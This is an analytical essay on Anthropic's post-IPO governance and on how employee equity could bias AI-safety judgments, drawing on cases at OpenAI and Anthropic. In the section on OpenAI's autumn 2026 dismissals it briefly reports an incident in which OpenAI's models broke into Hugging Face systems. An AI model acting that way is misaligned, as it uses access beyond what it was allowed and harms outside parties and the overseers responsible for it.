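Lichtenberg pointed out that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. In most companies, founders who sell or give away shares lose votes, so they must keep a large financial stake to keep control. Anthropic's founders can reduce their stakes, and with them the conflict of interest, without handing the company to investors. A founder who gives stock away may also keep its votes. Exhibits to the filing show that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

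Anthropic issues Class E shares to people because they work there. The shares pay no dividends and have no resale value. Popular AI described the votes attached to them as covering "specified protections". Holders also have Anthropic options and stock units, so they have a financial interest in how they vote.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The original design let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without its consent. In a Harvard forum article, lawyers described this power as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained experience and Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

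The threshold began at 75 percent of the voting power and was to reach 85 percent a year after the last stage of the trust's phase-in, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its claims against source documents. The count excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. At 85 percent, holders of a little over 15 percent of the eligible votes could have saved the trust. But the charter had a second route, through majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, which may have been much easier to arrange.

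By September 2026 the override was no longer in the charter. The only mechanism that loops found there was a conversion of Class T into ordinary shares, which needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He presumed that the separate trust agreement still allowed some large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust. Anthropic had not published that agreement, nor a voting agreement that might have bound the trust in choosing directors.

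The listing introduced special shares for the founders and employees. Mowshowitz read the registration statement as giving the founders a different route to overruling the trust if the employees side with them. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees a class of stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Stokel-Walker described the structure as very hard to change and wrote that several parties would have to agree. These accounts are consistent if the founders' share supplies the approval of stockholders in general and Class E supplies a second approval that the founders can't give themselves.

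On that reading, people with equity can ultimately overrule people without it. If the trust's directors blocked the release of a profitable model and the share price fell by $10, the average employee would lose more than $5 million on paper, and each founder would lose about $2.4 billion. The founders and employees could then vote to curb the trustees. Public investors would also lose money, but they could not start this process alone because they have less than half of the general vote.

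The staff vote also protects the trust, since founders who wanted to weaken it would have to persuade their employees. Many employees presumably chose Anthropic partly for its stated mission, and some might be more cautious than the founders. However, nearly all of them would have a large financial interest in the outcome of the vote. Nothing in the published description of Class E suggests that holders must be disinterested to vote.

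The founders' power will end once too few of them remain and the Class F share lapses. In Mowshowitz's view, the trust will then run Anthropic. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, the board would also divide at that point into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term, so that a hostile investor could not replace the whole board in one year. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by the mission would get the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

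### Whether guardians should be removable

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both pair a profit-seeking company with a separate body that controls it for the sake of a mission. Neither has resolved the tension between the two. According to the article, Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, considers Anthropic's model better because a supermajority of its investors could remove the mission's guardians by ending the trust.

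Guardians can be wrong, and nobody can easily correct them if they choose their own successors. They may also lose interest, or pursue aims that the founders and investors never agreed to. This can lead to lawsuits. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission, and that board later sued Unilever more than once. Investors may also be more willing to put money in if they know they can end such a dispute as a last resort. A company with no formal way out of its structure may look for an informal one. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

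Critics of the trust argue instead that if stockholders can rewrite the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent, the trustees have authority only as long as stockholders tolerate how they use it. The trustees may never use it in a serious dispute because they expect to lose, and outsiders could mistake their silence for approval. Critics also worried that an investor could buy enough shares to remove the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price.

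The trustees still have some power even if a supermajority of stockholders can overrule them, much as an American president's veto is useful although Congress can override it. Gathering a supermajority takes time and exposes the people who vote for it. Anthropic's founders would have to win over their staff and overrule the trustees in public, since listed companies must disclose the results of stockholder votes. That could embarrass founders who have described the trust as a check on themselves. The protection is weakest when a great deal of money depends on a quick decision, which is also when a conflict of interest matters most.

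Fried's argument, which Fortune published in June 2026, also fits the structure of that time better than the present one. The power he favoured belonged to investors. If Mowshowitz is right, it now belongs to the founders and staff, so it no longer offers outside investors much reassurance. The hostile buyer whom critics feared can no longer succeed while the Class F share exists, because no amount of Class A stock makes a majority. The remaining threat to the trust comes from the people inside the company whose safety judgments it is supposed to check.

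### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic called its capital and governance structure "novel" on the cover of its registration statement and restated there its directors' duty to balance interests. That duty doesn't require them to put the mission first, so they may count a fall in the share price as a reason to release a model. OpenAI Group's directors, by contrast, must ignore stockholders' interests on safety and security issues.

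Anthropic was blunter about control, warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, however they vote. It justified the founders' majority by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". These statements serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's warning to its first investors, and they do not oblige anyone to make a cautious decision.

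Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of the technology and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It mentions catastrophic risks to humanity, but he thought it treated most problems in controlling AI as routine. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but adopt the rest of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. He described Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed.

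Lawyers write registration statements partly to prevent lawsuits, so the tone may reveal little about what the directors would do in a crisis. The terms did not put buyers off, since the offering raised a record sum. Investors were already used to having few votes. Of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41 percent had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Investors are used to being outvoted by founders who want the company to grow, but a board that deliberately gave up a large part of its revenue for safety would be much less familiar.

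## How a financial stake could change a safety judgment

When a company gives up revenue for safety, its staff also become poorer, at least on paper. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued that almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger at an AI company stands to lose a great deal of money by doing so, because their equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash.

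A financial stake could affect a safety judgment in at least five ways, even if no one is dishonest. It could give people a direct incentive to favour release, or lead them to read unclear evidence hopefully. It could influence who takes the job. Unvested shares could keep a worried employee quiet, and colleagues whose wealth is at risk could put pressure on an evaluator who owns no stock.

### What one cautious opinion costs

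Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic has to advise whether to postpone a model's release. The sums that follow are illustrative and start from the average staff holding of about $44 million.

Because the awards are spread very unevenly, the calculations also use a smaller holding of $17.5 million. That would be the average if the founders' roughly $139 billion were included in the $232 billion staff total, but almost none of it is.

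If a delay cuts the share price by 5 percent, the evaluator loses about $2.2 million on the average holding, or $0.9 million on the smaller one. But her advice causes that loss only if it changes the decision. The managers might have postponed the model anyway because of other tests, or they might release it whatever she thinks. Her expected loss from advising caution is therefore the full loss multiplied by the chance that her advice changes the decision. The table's figures for that chance are guesses.

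| Person | Holding | Loss if the price falls 5% | Chance that their advice decides | Expected cost of advising caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator, smaller holding | $17.5 million | $0.9 million | 1% | about $9,000 |
| Evaluator, average holding | $44 million | $2.2 million | 1% | $22,000 |
| Early hire who heads a safety team | $100 million | $5 million | 10% | $500,000 |
| Founder who runs the company | $20 billion | $1 billion | 50% | $500 million |

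For the average evaluator, $22,000 before tax is 0.05 percent of their holding, and few people seem likely to knowingly slant a safety report for that. A founder's incentive is more than 20,000 times larger, because founders have far more stock and far more influence over decisions. A founder who gave away 80 percent of their shares, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do, would still face an expected personal cost of $100 million.

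A 5 percent fall in the share price is a lot for a short delay. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, and Quiroz-Gutierrez put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion the day after it listed. Five percent of that value is $55 billion, almost ten months of revenue. A delay of a few weeks would therefore cost staff much less than the table suggests, unless investors took it as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind its rivals. Staff could lose far more if Anthropic stopped competing altogether. If that halved the share price, the average holder would lose $22 million, and even the evaluator with a 1 percent chance of deciding the matter would have an expected loss of $220,000.

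### Hoping that the model is safe

The evaluator loses the $2.2 million whenever the company delays the model, whether or not her advice influenced the decision. She therefore has a reason to hope that the model passes its tests, even if she has no influence over the delay.

Safety tests of AI models often give unclear results, which makes it easy for hope to influence an evaluator's judgment. The evaluator has to decide how long to keep looking for a dangerous ability, whether a strange result is a fault in the test, and how much to trust a safeguard that nobody has yet seriously tried to break. Defenders of Scholl's position argue that nobody can measure AI risk well enough to make it obvious in any given case that the stakes are high. Even honourable people rationalize easily under those conditions. An evaluator whose opinion seldom decides anything also loses very little by making a mistake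 that suits them, so the small numbers in the table are less reassuring than they look.

A company can correct for ordinary errors by asking more people, because some will overestimate the risk and others will underestimate it. This doesn't work if everyone leans the same way. Suppose a company postpones a model when its evaluators put the chance of serious misuse above 5 percent, and the evidence supports an estimate of 6 percent. If twenty evaluators each lean two points towards the answer that would make them richer, their average is 4 percent and the company releases the model, even though nobody lied and correcting any one evaluator's bias would not have changed the result. Researchers have measured biases of this kind mainly in other professions, such as medicine.

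### Who takes the job

Stock could also affect safety judgments without changing anyone's mind, by influencing who applies for a job, who accepts it and who stays. Someone who thinks the technology is too dangerous to profit from may never apply. The people judging a model would then tend to be those who were already comfortable with the technology, and taking away their shares would not change their views.

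Anthropic seems to worry about applicants' motives. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the company was asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei had reportedly expressed concern about AI workers putting money ahead of the mission. The question may put off a few people who only want the money, but a candidate who wants the job can easily guess a good answer.

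Some people who accept the stock are worried about the risks. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, he wrote that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race by itself. Anthropic therefore does hire people who are worried, though its staff may still exclude worried people who would refuse on principle to work there.

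Carlsmith pointed out that the amount of pay matters as well as its form. If safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable, especially to strong researchers who care about both safety and money. The evaluators might then be less biased but also less skilled.

### Shares that vest only if you stay

A vesting schedule creates a different pressure, because employees who resign or are dismissed normally lose their unvested stock whether or not their advice changed anything. Based on figures in EconoTimes, Anthropic staff's unvested stock units were worth about $16 million per employee at the offer price.

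Resigning in protest would cost the average employee about $16 million for certain, more than 700 times the $22,000 expected cost of giving cautious advice. Even if public criticism carried only a 1 percent risk of dismissal, its expected cost would be $160,000. Raising concerns inside the company is usually much safer, but an employee may fear that managers will remember it when they decide on promotions and new awards.

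The pressure to keep quiet should fall as shares vest, but companies often grant new awards before the old ones have finished vesting. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reported that Anthropic gave Dario and Daniela Amodei each about 2.9 million more stock units in 2026, which vest quarterly over several years if they stay. Each grant was worth about $240 million at the offer price, just over 1 percent of what its recipient already owned. A recent hire whose wealth is all in unvested shares has much more reason to keep quiet than a founder.

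Carlsmith noted that the conflict starts before a new employee owns any equity, because she stands to receive it if she stays. He said he would try to live in a way that left him financially comfortable with quitting and with Anthropic's stock losing value. That is sensible, but it depends on a person still being comfortable with both after the stock has risen for several years.

### Colleagues with money at risk

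A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's staff about $11.6 billion. An evaluator paid only in cash would lose none of it, but she would know that her advice might cost her colleagues an average of $2.2 million each. Even if they never threatened her, they might ask for much stronger proof of danger than of safety.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2025, makes the fullest argument that staff as a group can pull a company away from its mission. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies with social aims to abandon them under market pressure. In their account, a shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a bidder who plans to pollute, because the price is good and one shareholder's refusal would hardly affect the outcome. An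 employee deciding whether to keep quiet until her shares vest faces much the same choice between certain money and a small chance of preventing harm.

Hart and Zingales were concerned with shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their structures to limit what investors can do. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, these structures guard against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want much the same things as investors and have more power to get them. Investors can vote or sell, but skilled staff can stop the work by leaving, and other AI companies would hire them at once. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after the board removed Altman, though its account of their motives is admittedly speculative.

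Stock can make employees as willing to take risks as investors are. Suppose a company considers a plan that is equally likely to triple its value or bankrupt it. An engineer with a salary and no stock gains nothing if the plan works and loses her job if it fails, so she would rather the company didn't try it. A colleague whose $2 million of stock would become worth either $6 million or nothing, $3 million on average, may well be in favour.

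The argument that equity encourages gambling is more convincing for a young company than for Anthropic today. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can absorb the loss of one, but many of Anthropic's staff have nearly all their wealth in a single stock. Someone with $44 million might well refuse to trade it for an even chance of $132 million or nothing. Options encourage gambling most when the share price is close to the price the holder must pay to buy the shares, because the holder then has little to lose. Anthropic's staff pay $2.91 a share on average for stock that listed at $83, so their options behave almost like ordinary shares.

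Rich employees may dislike risks to the company. That would make them wary of a scandal, but also of a long pause, which a safety evaluator might need them to accept.

### Arguments for taking the stock

Critics of paying safety evaluators in cash instead of stock have argued that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. If an evaluator with $44 million in stock advises a delay, her colleagues can see that the advice costs her money too, which makes it more credible. They may also find it easier to accept bad news from a member of the group than from a separately paid inspector. Others reply that a company should act on the evidence for a risk, whatever it cost someone to report it, and that if loyalty decides whether a warning is heeded, the process is already broken. The critics' argument is strongest if evaluators report risks and companies ignore them, and weakest if evaluators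 don't report the risks in the first place.

Outsiders would probably find an evaluator without shares more credible, because they can't easily tell which statements serve the company's interests. Many people already suspect that AI companies warn about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

After Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, Scholl raised his concern with him directly. Carlsmith accepted most of it. He agreed that equity could bias safety evaluations, and could also lead someone who judges the risk correctly to prefer what is best for shareholders. He thought both problems were worst among leaders, who have the most stock and influence, and wrote that refusing the equity would go far towards solving them.

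He still planned to take the stock. The money could go to good causes, and he acknowledged that his own security, freedom to choose future work, and ability to help his family also mattered to him. He was unsure which general policy would be best, and said he might later sell or give up the stock if his role or views changed.

Carlsmith is unusually candid about his own conflict of interest, but his plan to reconsider later whether to keep his stock is a weak point. If his influence and the share price both rise, the conflict will become more serious, and he will find it harder to resolve because giving up the stock will cost him more.

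Another Anthropic employee with equity said it hardly affected his decisions. He didn't notice it weighing on him when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought he was biased in many other ways, by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and his wish not to hurt people's feelings. His claim is plausible up to a point, since his advice probably has a small expected cost to him, and losing 5 percent of a large fortune changes few people's lives. But a critic replied that people are poor judges of their own biases, and someone who reads evidence too optimistically won't notice that either. The employee conceded that readers had no particular reason to believe him.

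Some staff defend their equity by saying they will do more good with it than someone else would. Anthropic has encouraged donations with a matching scheme. By one employee's account, the company adds $3 for every $1 that relatively early staff give, on up to half their equity, and matches later staff one for one on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee with $100 million in stock pledges half of it. With the match, charities would receive $200 million. If the match is also in stock, a 5 percent fall in the price would cost the charities $10 million, while the donor would lose $2.5 million on the half she keeps.

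A pledge reduces the donor's personal interest in the share price but adds a charitable one, which can be larger. Someone who believes that $10 million would save thousands of lives has a respectable reason to hope that a model ships on time, and such a reason is harder to distrust than greed. Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest covers this case, because a secondary interest does not have to be selfish. Some employees' pledges are legally binding, but Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders can revoke theirs.

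### Catastrophe, accidents and other biases

Equity could lead employees of AI companies to risk a catastrophe even though they would suffer in it like everyone else. Suppose the average holder would lose $2.2 million from a delay, and the delay could prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including her. Her influence on the decision scales both expected losses equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If she valued her own life at $440 million, ten times the value of her shares, releasing the model without delay would still be in her self-interest as long as it added less than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With 8 billion people in the world, a 0.5-point increase means an expected 40 million deaths.

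Most people care about their families and about strangers, so few would reason like this. But the public's protection then depends on employees' concern for others, which has to compete with the money. Self-interest offers even less protection against smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in another country, which could kill many people without harming anyone at the company.

Shareholders have some reason to be careful because accidents hurt the share price, but they may still gain from a risky release. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could harm Anthropic. Suppose an accident would halve the share price, releasing a model now rather than later adds a 2 percent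 chance of one, and delay would cost shareholders 5 percent of their investment. Releasing now would cost them 1 percent on average, so they would do better to release now unless the added chance of an accident exceeded 10 percent.

The share price also leaves out most of the harm. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so an accident that bankrupts it costs its shareholders the same whether it kills a thousand people or a million. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to its investors but little about dangers to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus. The share price is also a weaker deterrent if staff can sell before the harm appears. Most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell their vested shares by May 2027, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter pointed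 out that some dangers from AI may not appear for years.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This shows that a company whose staff hold a great deal of stock can slow down for security. It is a fairly easy case, though, because a thief would have taken some of the company's most valuable property, and a danger that fell only on outsiders would be a harder test.

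The remaining reply is that salary, status and loyalty also bias people, so removing the equity would achieve little. Carlsmith himself noted that someone on a cash salary may also avoid making trouble in order to keep it. Friendship and shared beliefs may well influence a typical evaluator more than her stock does, especially if her judgment is unlikely to decide anything.

Leaders can have far more at stake in equity than in salary. Gerut reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei each earn a salary of $1.4 million. A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost either of them about $1 billion, or roughly 700 years of salary. Salary also tends to reward keeping the company stable, while stock rewards growth. Equity also adds to the bias from loyalty to colleagues, which becomes a stronger reason to favour release when those colleagues have millions of dollars at stake. A company can't easily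 prevent that loyalty, but it does decide how to pay its evaluators.

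## What happened when staff money and safety decisions met

No published study seems to have measured how stock affects the safety judgments of AI company employees. The nearest evidence comes from a few disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic in which staff had a lot of money at stake and had to decide what to do, usually quickly.

### The November 2023 crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, three outsiders who held no equity in OpenAI.

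People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was a safety decision. WilmerHale's review concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but the legal publication Lawfare held that the board had stopped trusting Altman to be candid about matters relevant to safety. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled memos on what they regarded as Altman's deceptions, and some directors treated these as evidence against him. The dispute was probably about whether the directors could believe Altman, which matters for safety because a part-time board learns most of what it knows from management.

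OpenAI's employees had money at risk. According to press reports at the time, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' stakes at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in early 2023. The sale was unlikely to go through if the company fell apart.

The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* lists news at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, November 20, that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that Altman, Greg Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. At 6:49 a.m., it lists news that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, which called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier,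 also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Altman returned within days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI went ahead with the share sale and gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said staff had been told that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once. Some hoped to make a lot of money from the share sale, she said, while others loved their team, believed in the work or did not want to lose their jobs, and some were afraid of crossing Altman. Toner had lost her board seat because of the letter, so she had no reason to flatter the people who signed it, but she did not rank money above their other motives.

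In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman remembers the staff's response as loyalty. He says people streamed out of the office, cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and gave speeches in one another's gardens about what to do next. About 95 percent signed the letter demanding that he and Altman return, he says, and so many people opened the document that Google Docs briefly crashed. His memory may be biased because the letter supported him, but the behavior he describes is hard to explain by a share sale alone.

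Distrust of the board was also a reasonable motive. Employees knew Altman, and the four directors who dismissed him never gave them a specific example of what he had done. Fortune (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board appointed, promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out what had led to the dismissal.

The Microsoft offer makes it harder to infer the signers' motives from the letter. They threatened to join Altman's new team at Microsoft, whose chief technology officer wrote publicly that OpenAI staff who came would have roles matching their pay. A threat to resign is better evidence of people's motives when they risk something by making it, and these signers risked little. Nobody knows whether Microsoft would also have made up for the lost share sale. If not, staff who wanted that money had a strong reason to prefer Altman's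 return to joining Microsoft.

One test of the financial motive would be whether employees with nothing to sell signed less often than those with large stakes, but no such breakdown is public. About 95 percent signed, leaving only some 40 people who did not, so recent hires, who had little or nothing to sell that autumn, must have signed in large numbers too. That counts against the share sale as the only motive, though recent hires also expected their stock to grow. The episode does show that a board made up mostly of people without stakes could not make its decision hold against staff who had them. Sutskever, who had worked with those colleagues for years, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

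### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release in which they promised never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which was pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to press accounts, and made up most of what his family owned.

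The news site Vox published the terms that May. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and that it embarrassed him. Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, though a chief executive may well sign them without reading every clause.

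Kokotajlo therefore kept his money, but when he refused, he could not have known that he would. Leopold Aschenbrenner faced a similar choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, OpenAI fired him and Pavel Izmailov, another safety researcher, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would not sign the exit papers.

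This is the best-documented case of equity affecting what people at an AI company could say about safety, because the contracts themselves linked the two and nobody has to guess at motives. It is evidence about speech after leaving, not about whether anyone slanted a test result while employed. We also don't know how many people signed and then withheld criticism they would otherwise have made. The secrecy clause was designed to hide the agreements from outsiders, and it did so until someone refused to sign.

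In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Kokotajlo was one of the organizers. The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop retaliating against critics by withholding vested economic benefits. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

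Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but skeptical, noting that the harms of language models over the previous year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The skepticism was fair because the letter described no specific incident. But someone bound by a confidentiality agreement would find it hard to describe one, so the lack of detail is weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

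OpenAI's reversal protected only vested equity. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them at any time, and someone who lost their job could lose lucrative future payouts. Transformer also pointed out that the company's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI against the same complaints.

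Equity did not keep everyone at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by that August. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and blamed the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish. That pressure came from a company protecting its commercial position, and may or may not have been related to the personal holdings of the people applying it.

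### A resignation before the first shares vested

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. His post on X accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and reached more than 115 million people.

He left Anthropic after four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said employees must stay for six months before any stock vests, so he left with none and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

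He did not disclose the size of his grant. If it was $10 million and vested evenly over four years, staying two more months to reach the six-month mark would have earned him an eighth of it, or $1.25 million. He would have forfeited the rest even if he had waited. Many people would have waited the two months, and nobody would have noticed if he had.

OpenAI's staff no longer face that choice. In December 2025 the company told them it was ending its own six-month wait for equity to vest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, then head of applications, said the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. She presumably meant risks in their work, but new hires can also risk a dispute with the company if they would keep some stock afterward.

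Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. If anything, this gave him a reason to keep quiet, since a general slowdown in AI would reduce the value of his shares. He also criticized both OpenAI and its rival, which doesn't fit very well with a suspicion that he was trying to damage the rival for his own gain. The equity may, however, have made him comfortable enough to resign.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He described competition as the problem and hardly mentioned personal wealth. People who own the winner's stock may find arguments about competition easier to believe,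 but Coxon did not say so.

Some of Coxon's colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huamani (2026) counted two current employees who supported the post. Hubinger presumably held a lot of Anthropic stock, and the company was about two months from selling shares to the public, so his reply suggests that his stock had not silenced him. The offering still raised a record sum, so his candor cost him little, if anything.

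The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that Coxon was due to testify on October 5 at a New York City Council hearing on AI safeguards, alongside representatives of the large AI companies. The strain between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement continued after the listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November the company was losing allies who had helped build it.

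### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public in early October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers gave a very different account, and Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

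The researchers say they were given narrower reasons, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

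Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press, asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Neither the letter nor OpenAI's public statements cite equity as a factor in the dismissals. Balesni's charge concerns the corporation's interests, which a manager with no stock could also have put first. Unvested stock may well add to the fear the letter describes, but the three attribute that fear to unclear rules and abrupt terminations. It is not publicly known how much unvested stock they lost.

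The law probably did not protect the dismissed researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who share information with private third parties or the press. He declined to judge the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, came to a similar view of their legal position and noted that the companies were beginning to invite in outside safety groups while OpenAI was refusing to tolerate unsanctioned contact with them.

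The reasons for an earlier dismissal are just as unclear. In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, just after she had been on a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company alleged she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Stock gives people a reason to favor a feature that might bring in more subscribers, but no public evidence links anyone's holdings to her removal.

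### The protest over political money

OpenAI staff have also collectively pressured one of the company's leaders. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the fund said they would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticized the donation as an attempt by company leaders to block AI regulation. In June 2026, ten days after OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the fund had distracted people at the company.

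The change came to light only on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credited the employees with the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival fund with an obvious interest in claiming a victory, credited both the employees and pressure from outside the company. In July, a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for the alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found the same split in staff donations more widely.

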